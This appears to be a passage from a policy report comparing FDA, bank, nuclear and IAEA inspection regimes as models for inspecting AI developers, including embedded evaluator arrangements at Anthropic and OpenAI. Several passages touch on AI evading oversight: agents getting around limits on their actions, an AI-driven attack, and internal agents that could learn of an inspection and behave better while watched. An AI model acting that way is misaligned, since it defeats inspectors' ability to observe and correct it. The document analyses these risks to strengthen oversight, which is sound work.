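The FDA can also demand records before or instead of a visit, at the company's expense. It may ask for anything it could have inspected on site, but it must describe the records and explain why it isn't waiting to inspect them there. The FDA calls this a mandatory remote assessment. It also runs voluntary ones, such as live video tours, which companies can decline without penalty.

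If a company cooperates, its records may be enough for the FDA to act on. FDA's *Tianjin Kilo Pharmaceutical Sci-tech Co., Ltd* (2026) is a warning letter about manufacturing faults that the agency identified from records it first requested in July 2025. The letter came 13 months after that first request, so this method can be slow.

Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical, a Chinese maker of non-prescription drugs, sent the FDA none of the records it requested. According to FDA's *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026), the agency asked for them on 20 January 2026 and again on 4 February. The company's American agent requested more time, got a short extension and then stopped responding. A courier confirmed delivery of another request in March. On 3 June the FDA put all the company's drugs on an import alert, and it later explained that without the records it had "no indication of the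 level of quality assurance" at the plant. The warning letter relied on a separate ban on refusing access to records and did not mention section 501(j), perhaps because no inspection had been scheduled for the company to limit.

The import alert for plants that refuse inspection relies on section 501(j). A company generally stays on the alert until the FDA has completed an inspection (FDA, 2026). A listed company may submit reports from private auditors, but the FDA uses them only to decide how soon to visit. This is stricter than most proposals for AI, in which private auditors would do much of the examining.

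The refusal rule is strongest when it leads to an import ban, because the FDA can turn away a shipment just for appearing to be adulterated, without going to court first. To seize drugs from an American factory or shut it down, the FDA would need government lawyers to persuade a judge. The rule is weak against a foreign plant with no interest in American customers. Import bans can also be slow. Jagsonpal Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company, turned inspectors away from its registered address on 15 March 2024 and withheld documents after letting them in five days later. FDA's *Jagsonpal Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2025) dates the import alert to January 2025, ten months after the first refusal.

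### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace-safety inspector asked to see the non-public areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The firm had come up on the agency's list, though nobody had complained about it. The owner refused to admit the inspector without a warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner.

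But the Court made such warrants easy to get. The agency can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how often it inspects each kind of firm. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars, where police found stolen vehicles. It reasoned that people who enter such a trade expect less privacy, and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspecting without a warrant must be necessary to serve that interest, and the law must limit what inspectors may do clearly enough to stand in for a warrant.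 A federal appeals court had already applied the exception to drug manufacturing in 1981.

An inspector's right to enter may not include a right to use force. In a 1970 case about liquor inspectors who had forced a lock, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had made it an offence to refuse entry but had not authorised force. The FDA can therefore ask for a warrant when a drug maker refuses entry, but it seldom does. In fiscal year 1988 it made more than 20,000 inspections and sought warrants in only twelve cases. Walsh (2019), in *Court Blesses FDA’s Rarely Used Administrative Search Warrant Authority*, reports that the agency still described seeking warrants as unusual, though useful where a company had improperly refused information.

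A business can challenge a warrant after a judge issues it. In March 2003 a New Jersey magistrate judge issued one for Wedgewood Village Pharmacy without first hearing from the business. The pharmacy then asked the judge to cancel it, arguing that it fell under the Act's exemption for ordinary pharmacies (Rosen 2003, *In Re Establishment Inspection Of*). It lost, and lost again in 2005, when the appeals court also allowed the FDA to consider how many prescriptions a pharmacy filled in deciding whether it was exempt, according to Drug Topics' *Court says FDA can inspect compounding pharmacies*.

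In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail, and the Court held that hotels must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they face punishment. A subpoena meets this requirement because the recipient can object in court first. The Court also suggested that officers who feared someone would alter a register could guard it while they waited for a ruling. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an order barring it from altering or deleting its logs.

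### Is AI development closely regulated?

Under present law, AI development probably isn't a closely regulated industry. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court said it had only ever found four industries to be closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It left out hotels, even though they needed licences and had to follow health rules. American AI developers do not need a federal licence, though some states have begun to regulate them. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But that is a much weaker requirement than having to admit a government inspector without a warrant.

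A new statute could change this. The *Patel* majority remarked that nothing about running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". After the July attack, a government lawyer could argue with some force that AI development does pose such a risk. That argument could succeed even though the industry is young. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court observed that if only long-regulated industries could qualify, nuclear power never would. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state's massage businesses were closely regulated.

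The government would also have to show that it needed to inspect without a warrant. It would argue that a developer can delete or alter logs in seconds, faster than a junkyard can get rid of a car. Developers could reply that a judge can issue a warrant quickly and in secret, and that an order to preserve evidence can take effect at once. They could add that their servers hold millions of users' private conversations, which are far more sensitive than a junkyard's list of car parts. The privacy argument seems to be their best, because it works even if a court accepts that AI is dangerous.

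The answer also affects whether courts would uphold a refusal rule. The government generally cannot punish someone for insisting on a warrant that the Constitution requires. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his warehouse without a warrant. A law that banned a developer's models because the developer had asked to see a warrant would face the same objection.

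Congress could avoid this problem by banning a model only after its developer had defied a warrant, which inspectors could usually get quickly. It could also make inspection a condition of a licence to sell models, though no such licence exists yet. Licensing looks legally safer because the Court in *See* said that it was not questioning licensing programmes that require an inspection before "marketing a product".

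### Applying the drug model to AI

Drug inspectors visit the place where a company makes or holds its products. An AI developer may train a model in another company's data centre while its own engineers control the work from an office hundreds of miles away. An inspector walking through the data centre would see rows of machines but learn very little about the model.

A provision that Congress added to section 704 in December 2022 would be a better template. For drug studies, it gives the FDA access to any electronic system that a site uses to hold, process or analyse study records. An AI developer's "factory" would then include its training, testing and monitoring systems, wherever the hardware was. Inspectors would need accounts on those systems and someone to explain them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that examiners check, among other things, whether alerts about agents reach someone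 who reviews them and whether agents can get around limits on their actions.

The AI equivalent of a factory would also have to include contractors. The FDA told Jagsonpal in its letter that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. A similar rule for AI would have covered Irregular, the partner involved in Anthropic's incidents. A visit of a few days, like the one in Tianjin, would only show how these systems worked that week, which is one reason to consider inspectors who stay on site.

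The "product" could mean one version of a model or everything the developer sells. Section 501(j) points to the broader reading, because it covers every drug from the plant. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer that kept inspectors out of one research system might have to withdraw its public chatbot and the models that other companies had built into their products. A regulator might never dare to carry out such a threat. The FDA faces a similar problem with scarce medicines, and has sometimes allowed their import from plants whose other drugs it had barred. An AI regulator would also want milder options, such as a ban on new releases. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict a model's access to the market.

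A ban on sale has less force when the most dangerous model, like the one behind most of the July attack, is not for sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can cause harm without being deployed outside the company. Section 704 would be a poor guide for such models because it exempts people who make drugs solely for research, and not for sale, from its broader inspection of records. That exemption makes some sense for a chemical that stays in a laboratory, but an AI agent in a laboratory may be able to reach the internet. The Wedgewood case also suggests that developers would spend years arguing over who qualified for such an exemption.

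An AI law could solve part of this problem by covering the training and internal use of models as well as their sale. It could also bar a developer from selling its public models if it refused access to an internal one. Most large developers would then have a great deal to lose by refusing. The threat would be a weaker deterrent for a start-up funded by investors' money, or for a developer that expected to gain more from using its best model for its own research than from selling access to it.

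Once a developer has published a model's weights, a ban on sale does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. A drug maker can recall a batch by its number, and customs officers can stop a container at a port, but neither method works for files on thousands of private computers. A regulator could stop cloud companies from offering the model, though this might hurt those companies more than the developer that refused inspection. Inspectors would have to examine open-weight models before release, while the developer still needed some form of permission.

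## Inspectors who work on site: banks, nuclear plants and AI companies

Bank and nuclear regulators keep inspectors permanently at the sites that worry them most, which makes it harder for a company to improve its practices just for a visit. AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices, but only by agreement and mostly for weeks or months at a time.

### Bank examiners

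The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered American banks. Under section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, its examiners can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question officers under oath. They do not need a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The statute lists no subjects as off limits, unlike the law on drug inspections, which excludes prices and financial data.

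Most banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months. Charnock and colleagues note that the OCC keeps examiners on site all the time at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Banks pay for their supervision through fees that the OCC sets, so examiners don't have to negotiate contracts with them.

An examiner who finds a problem usually starts with informal pressure. The OCC describes the problem to the bank's board as a "matter requiring attention", the board promises to fix it, and examiners check whether it has done so. Regulators also rate each bank from 1 to 5, and a poor rating can hold up a merger and raise the price of deposit insurance. If the problem persists, the regulator may ask the board to sign a memorandum of understanding, which no court will enforce. Most banks comply at this stage because they know regulators have formal powers under section 1818 to order a bank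 to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives.

Bankers complain that examiners can influence business decisions through informal pressure that no judge reviews. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed limiting matters requiring attention largely to legal violations and practices that could do material financial harm.

Examiners' findings are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating. The usual reasons are that a leaked warning could start a run and that bankers speak more freely in private. But because of this secrecy, outsiders can rarely tell whether examiners are doing their job until a bank fails. As an exception, Section 481 allows the Comptroller to publish the report on a bank that has not followed the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days, after giving the bank 90 days' notice.

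British regulators can also make a firm pay for a report by an outside expert. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority require one from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover and either picks the expert or approves the firm's choice. Anyone who has provided services to the firm on the matter must help the expert, and a court can order them to.

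In 2014 the FCA used this power to find out how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The consultancy Promontory delivered its report in 2016. The FCA published only summaries, citing legal limits on disclosure. A House of Commons committee then demanded the full report and published it in February 2018.

### Nuclear resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors to American nuclear plants in the late 1970s, and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Charnock and colleagues report that the NRC stations at least two at each plant. Residents walk through the plant, watch the control room, and read the logs where workers record faults.

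A federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. 50.70, gives inspectors at nuclear plants their access. The plant's owner must provide them with rent-free office space. It must also give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. The owner therefore can't make inspectors follow a slower procedure than its own employees do.

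The regulation also bars the plant's employees and contractors from announcing that an inspector is on site, unless the inspector asks them to. Without this rule, a guard at the gate could phone the control room, and the inspector might not see an ordinary night shift.

A resident inspector cannot shut down a reactor alone. Residents report to a regional office of the NRC, which can fine the owner or order a shutdown. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, except on security matters. Bank regulators keep theirs confidential, partly because a bad report could cause a run on the bank.

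### What inspectors on site have missed

Inspectors who work on site can still overlook serious problems. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades by a unit in London. A U.S. Senate subcommittee reported the following year that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at the bank, but they had tolerated missing reports and had not investigated repeated breaches of the unit's risk limits.

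Wells Fargo employees opened perhaps two million accounts that customers had not asked for, and regulators fined the bank in 2016. An internal OCC review in 2017 found that the agency's examiners had known since January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming their sales targets. The examiners raised the complaints with the executive in charge but did not investigate the cause.

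One explanation for such lapses is capture, in which inspectors adopt the views of the firms they inspect. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed the risks behind the financial crisis. He described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and sought consensus before acting. One person he interviewed told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

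Regulators try to limit capture with rules about inspectors' careers. The NRC moves its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years, and senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job with a bank they supervised. But each rotation removes someone who has learned how the site works. Charnock and colleagues suggest that off-site staff could review the findings, which would avoid losing that knowledge.

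Some inspection failures have causes other than capture. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the coolant. The resident inspectors had known of warning signs, such as air filters that clogged unusually fast, but had not realised what they meant. In late 2001, NRC staff worried about cracks in reactors of this type had drafted an order for the plant to shut down by the end of the year, but the agency let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to save the owner money, which the NRC's chairman disputed. The owner later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information.

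The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a clearer case of slow escalation. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, found that in November 2021 supervisors identified serious weaknesses in how the bank managed its cash. In May 2022 they identified serious weaknesses in its board and risk management too. That August they began preparing a memorandum of understanding, but they had not delivered it when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. By then the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for its peers. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

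Silicon Valley Bank was too small to have examiners permanently on site, as the OCC does at the largest banks, so daily contact with its managers probably doesn't explain why supervision failed. The examiners had enough access to find several of the problems. But sixteen months passed between their first warning about them and the bank's collapse, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time.

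### The first embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues use the term "embedded assessment" for an examination by outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like that of its employees. The first was METR's three-week test of part of Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026. Anthropic made some repairs quickly. It fixed one gap, which had left some agent activity unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR found it. But METR's public account describes no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a problem.

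The investigation at OpenAI after the July attack had tighter limits. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, without access to the main model and subject to OpenAI's redactions. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the researchers could clear up questions and fix weaknesses in earlier drafts. OpenAI also gave them a fuller set of transcripts at their request. Using AI to analyse the material cost about $400,000.

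OpenAI deserves some credit for agreeing to the extra days. But if an eighth question came up during a bank examination, the examiner could pursue it without the bank's permission.

### Designing a longer arrangement

Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that developers and evaluators face, and recommend an option for each. At a minimum, they want evaluators to examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, how it restricts what those agents can do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. They also recommend that evaluators have the same access to systems, documents and staff as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and that the developer give a reason if it refuses a request.

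One argument for keeping evaluators at AI companies continuously is that one-off reviews soon go out of date and let a developer invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits would show ordinary working conditions, but they are hard to arrange when visitors must first be vetted and given company laptops. Permanent evaluators would already be vetted and have laptops.

The terms should protect evaluators from being sued for agreed testing and let them control what they write. Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because it disliked them, and evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The developer would then say publicly which recommendations it planned to adopt.

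A senior employee responsible for safety would have to answer for the company's response, and serious disputes would go to the board or a similar body. Charnock and colleagues think the worst cases should eventually go to a government body, but they leave this out of their starting recommendations. They say it may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, because the prospect could deter developers. Their scheme therefore has no equivalent of the formal orders that make banks take informal warnings seriously.

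### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei promised desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

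Ten days later, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish. Computer security researchers commonly allow this time, since publishing a flaw early can help attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about how a company makes decisions.

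Gyges rejects the comparison with bank supervision, and argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, and quotes its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Nobody has shown that such ties softened METR's conclusions, and its reports have embarrassed both companies. Still, the New York Fed's experience suggests that honest people can become deferential without noticing.

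### Access at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying out its promise. On 15 October, it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

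METR was already working at Anthropic, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

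The work also showed METR what Anthropic had left out of its public statements. In August the company's public report said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the same report put the best estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had little basis for that second judgment.

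Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Amodei had proposed limiting redactions to certain kinds of sensitive material, but the terms of this assessment let Anthropic cut any non-public information. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because a report on what speeds up AI research could show them how to do it. METR could still state that Anthropic had made cuts and describe in general terms what was missing.

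Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. No regulator had commissioned METR's report, whereas the committee in the Royal Bank of Scotland case could go to a regulator that had commissioned the report and held a copy.

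### Access at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The terms of the assessments fall short of what Altman promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of some of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who do the review, and the announcement says their access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars them from publishing results about such models. That restriction would have covered the model behind most of the July attack. A safety committee of the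 OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

Apollo Research has a larger role. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to cut a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

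NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who has not been pre-approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be wrong or repeating a rumour. But it also gives OpenAI control over employees' accounts, the evidence it finds hardest to control. After OpenAI dismissed three safety employees that autumn, few of their former colleagues are likely to volunteer.

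Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy the companies' nonbinding accord with the White House, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. His conclusion seems right on the published terms, though Transluce and OpenAI describe the work as a first step, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

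### When the host cannot set the terms

A law modelled on the nuclear regulation would remove several of these restrictions. Inspectors would choose whom to interview, and the company could not lawfully limit them to a list of approved employees. They could open the same systems as the company's own safety staff without asking permission. If they found something alarming, the company could not end their access by letting the contract lapse. Such a law would probably have to make this access a condition of a licence, since an ordinary inspection warrant covers a particular visit, not years of daily presence.

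The nuclear rule against announcing an inspector's arrival would need new wording for AI companies. It bars employees and contractors from telling "other persons at the facility", but a developer's internal agents may read calendars and staff messages, so they could learn of the visit without anyone telling them. An agent that behaves better when it expects scrutiny could then do so for the whole visit.

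Compulsion could also make hosts less open. A company that invites evaluators has some reason to help them understand what they see, while one that must admit them may route every answer through its lawyers. Charnock and colleagues warn that even under a friendly arrangement, employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators cannot see. A law can forbid this, but enforcing it depends on inspectors noticing.

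The public might also learn less from a regulator that could issue orders. METR cannot give Anthropic orders, so its influence comes mainly from publishing. A regulator with that power might prefer the confidential methods of bank supervision, and developers would certainly ask for them. The NRC's practice of publishing inspection reports is a better model for AI, because a developer has no depositors who might panic. Trade secrets would still justify some redactions, but the regulator would decide what to redact and would keep the full report.

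Britain's skilled-person reviews suggest how a regulator could inspect AI companies without first hiring hundreds of technical inspectors. It could require a developer to pay for an assessment by a group such as METR or Apollo, choose the questions and receive the unredacted report. Contractors' duty to help would extend to outside testing firms like Anthropic's partner Irregular. But the same few groups would do the work, with the same social ties. If developers resented their reports, the groups could also lose the voluntary access that much of their research depends on.

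In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues for going further. Supervision, as Wills defines it, gives officials the power to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it, at times with limited accountability. Wills would allow it only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could actually work. Wills concludes that supervising developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets this test.

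The events of 2026 support the first part of Wills's case. Fixed rules and requests for documents would have had little chance of catching a message board that OpenAI's own leaders did not understand. Whether the goal outweighs the risks of discretion depends on how dangerous one thinks these systems are, though attacks on outside companies make it harder to call the danger hypothetical. The last condition is the most doubtful, because banks and nuclear plants have had expert supervisors for decades who still missed problems or acted too late. An AI supervisor would also have to compete with the developers for the few people who understand the systems.

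It would also have to act much faster. The attack on Hugging Face was winding down within about a day. An inspector based at OpenAI could have limited the damage only by noticing the attack within hours and having the authority to order an immediate stop to the test. Neither a bank examiner nor a resident inspector at a nuclear plant can give such an order alone.

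## Inspection across borders: nuclear safeguards and foreign auditors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can station inspectors at American plants because American law requires the owners to admit them. Inspectors abroad have only the rights the host government has granted, and if it turns them away, they cannot ask a judge for a warrant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, met determined resistance in North Korea and Iran. American audit regulators had a similar problem in China until 2022, when China admitted them after a threat from Congress.

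### How nuclear safeguards work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, sets out a system similar to bookkeeping. A state divides its nuclear plants into areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and keeps the records for at least five years. It sends the IAEA an opening inventory, then reports every change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurs.

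The plant's operator periodically measures the nuclear material actually present. Inspectors then calculate the "material unaccounted for", which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, minus the closing stock. If an area began with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 20 and shipped 30, it should hold 90. If the operator finds only 88, inspectors have to decide whether measurement errors could explain the missing two. The IAEA regards 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

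Inspectors take their own measurements and, between visits, rely on seals and cameras. If a seal is unbroken and the camera shows that nobody opened the store, inspectors don't need to measure everything again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they may have to rebuild the accounts from the beginning.

On routine inspections, IAEA inspectors may visit only agreed points in a plant and look at the records. The state can also reject individual inspectors. If the IAEA thinks the state's information is inadequate, it can call for a special inspection, which may cover other places. But it must consult the state first, and the model agreement provides for extra access only "in agreement with the State". In an urgent case, the IAEA's 35-country board of governors can tell the state to act without delay. A state that still refuses is breaking its agreement, but it can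 still keep the inspectors out.

This system could miss plants that a state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. An IAEA brochure cites Iraq and North Korea as the reasons for the Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol is voluntary, but a state that adopts it must declare much more, including the use of every building on its nuclear sites. The IAEA can then visit places on those sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours or less if its inspectors are already there for another purpose. It can also name other locations where it wants to test for traces of nuclear material.

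A state with secrets to protect can ask for managed access, or inspection under agreed limits. A plant might cover a machine's control panel but let inspectors swab the floor for uranium dust. The limits must still allow the IAEA to establish credibly that the state is not hiding nuclear material or activities at the site.

If the board finds a state in breach, or cannot verify that its material is still in peaceful use, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

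### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, and laboratory analysis indicated that the country had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made.

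The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the agency's director general invoked the special inspection procedure in February 1993 and that North Korea refused to let inspectors into either site. On 12 March it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. The board found it in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. An IAEA report from that year shows that a week later the agency offered to protect any military secrets at the two sites. North Korea did not respond.

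On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply, but did not impose sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to the campaign group WISE International. It continued to restrict inspections, and in spring 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its main reactor without letting inspectors select rods to measure, which destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had produced.

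The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze. The agreement put off the question of the waste sites for years. It collapsed in late 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

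Within a year, inspectors had used traces of material to show that North Korea's declaration was probably false. But the refusal kept them from learning how much plutonium was missing, and their findings gave them no power to go and look. Only a bargain stopped production for a time, and North Korea accepted it because it was getting something in return.

### Iran and the loss of continuity

Under a 2015 deal with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted much closer monitoring and was freed from many sanctions. The IAEA installed extra cameras and electronic monitors, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and began withholding the recordings from some cameras. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment. Inspectors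 could still visit its enrichment plants, but they could no longer track how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, it was making. In 2023 Iran used its right to reject inspectors to bar several of the most experienced ones.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States later joined the bombing. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. At the end of the month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

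Inspectors regained some access, and in November 2025 the head of the IAEA (2025) reported inspections at many of the undamaged facilities. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. That June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's head expected inspections to go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But fighting resumed, and the bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors.

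In September the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral since 2006 (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)). The Council passed a series of sanctions after the 2006 referral. New sanctions are unlikely this time, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any measure. Iran was already under heavy sanctions and had been at war for months, so the Council had little left to threaten it with.

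By mid-November, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Nobody outside Iran could verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began in 2025 (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026).

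Iran denies that it is in breach. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" and that treaty law excuses a state in such circumstances. The European Union answered in *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances and that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran's argument is good for visits during a bombing campaign but weaker for its failure to report where its uranium is, which it could do without admitting anyone. But such a report would help anyone planning another strike, and a government that expects this will be reluctant to make one. Iran has complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has pressed the IAEA on confidentiality.

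Before the war, inspectors had measured Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram, but seventeen months later that figure showed only how much Iran had held then.

### How American audit inspectors got into China

After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. Foreign auditors had to accept inspection too. Dozens of countries allowed it, but China refused, citing state secrecy and its sovereignty. American exchanges kept listing Chinese companies. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented roughly $300 million of sales.

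The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law that December. Under the Act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting auditors. The SEC then names the companies that use those auditors. If the SEC names a company three years in a row, it must ban trading in the company's shares in the United States, on or off exchanges.

The PCAOB made its formal finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, and the SEC began naming companies in March 2022. The SEC eventually named more than 150, including Alibaba. In April 2022, Chinese regulators proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead on-site inspections. In August, the two sides signed an agreement under which the PCAOB could choose which audits to examine, see the auditors' complete working papers and interview their staff.

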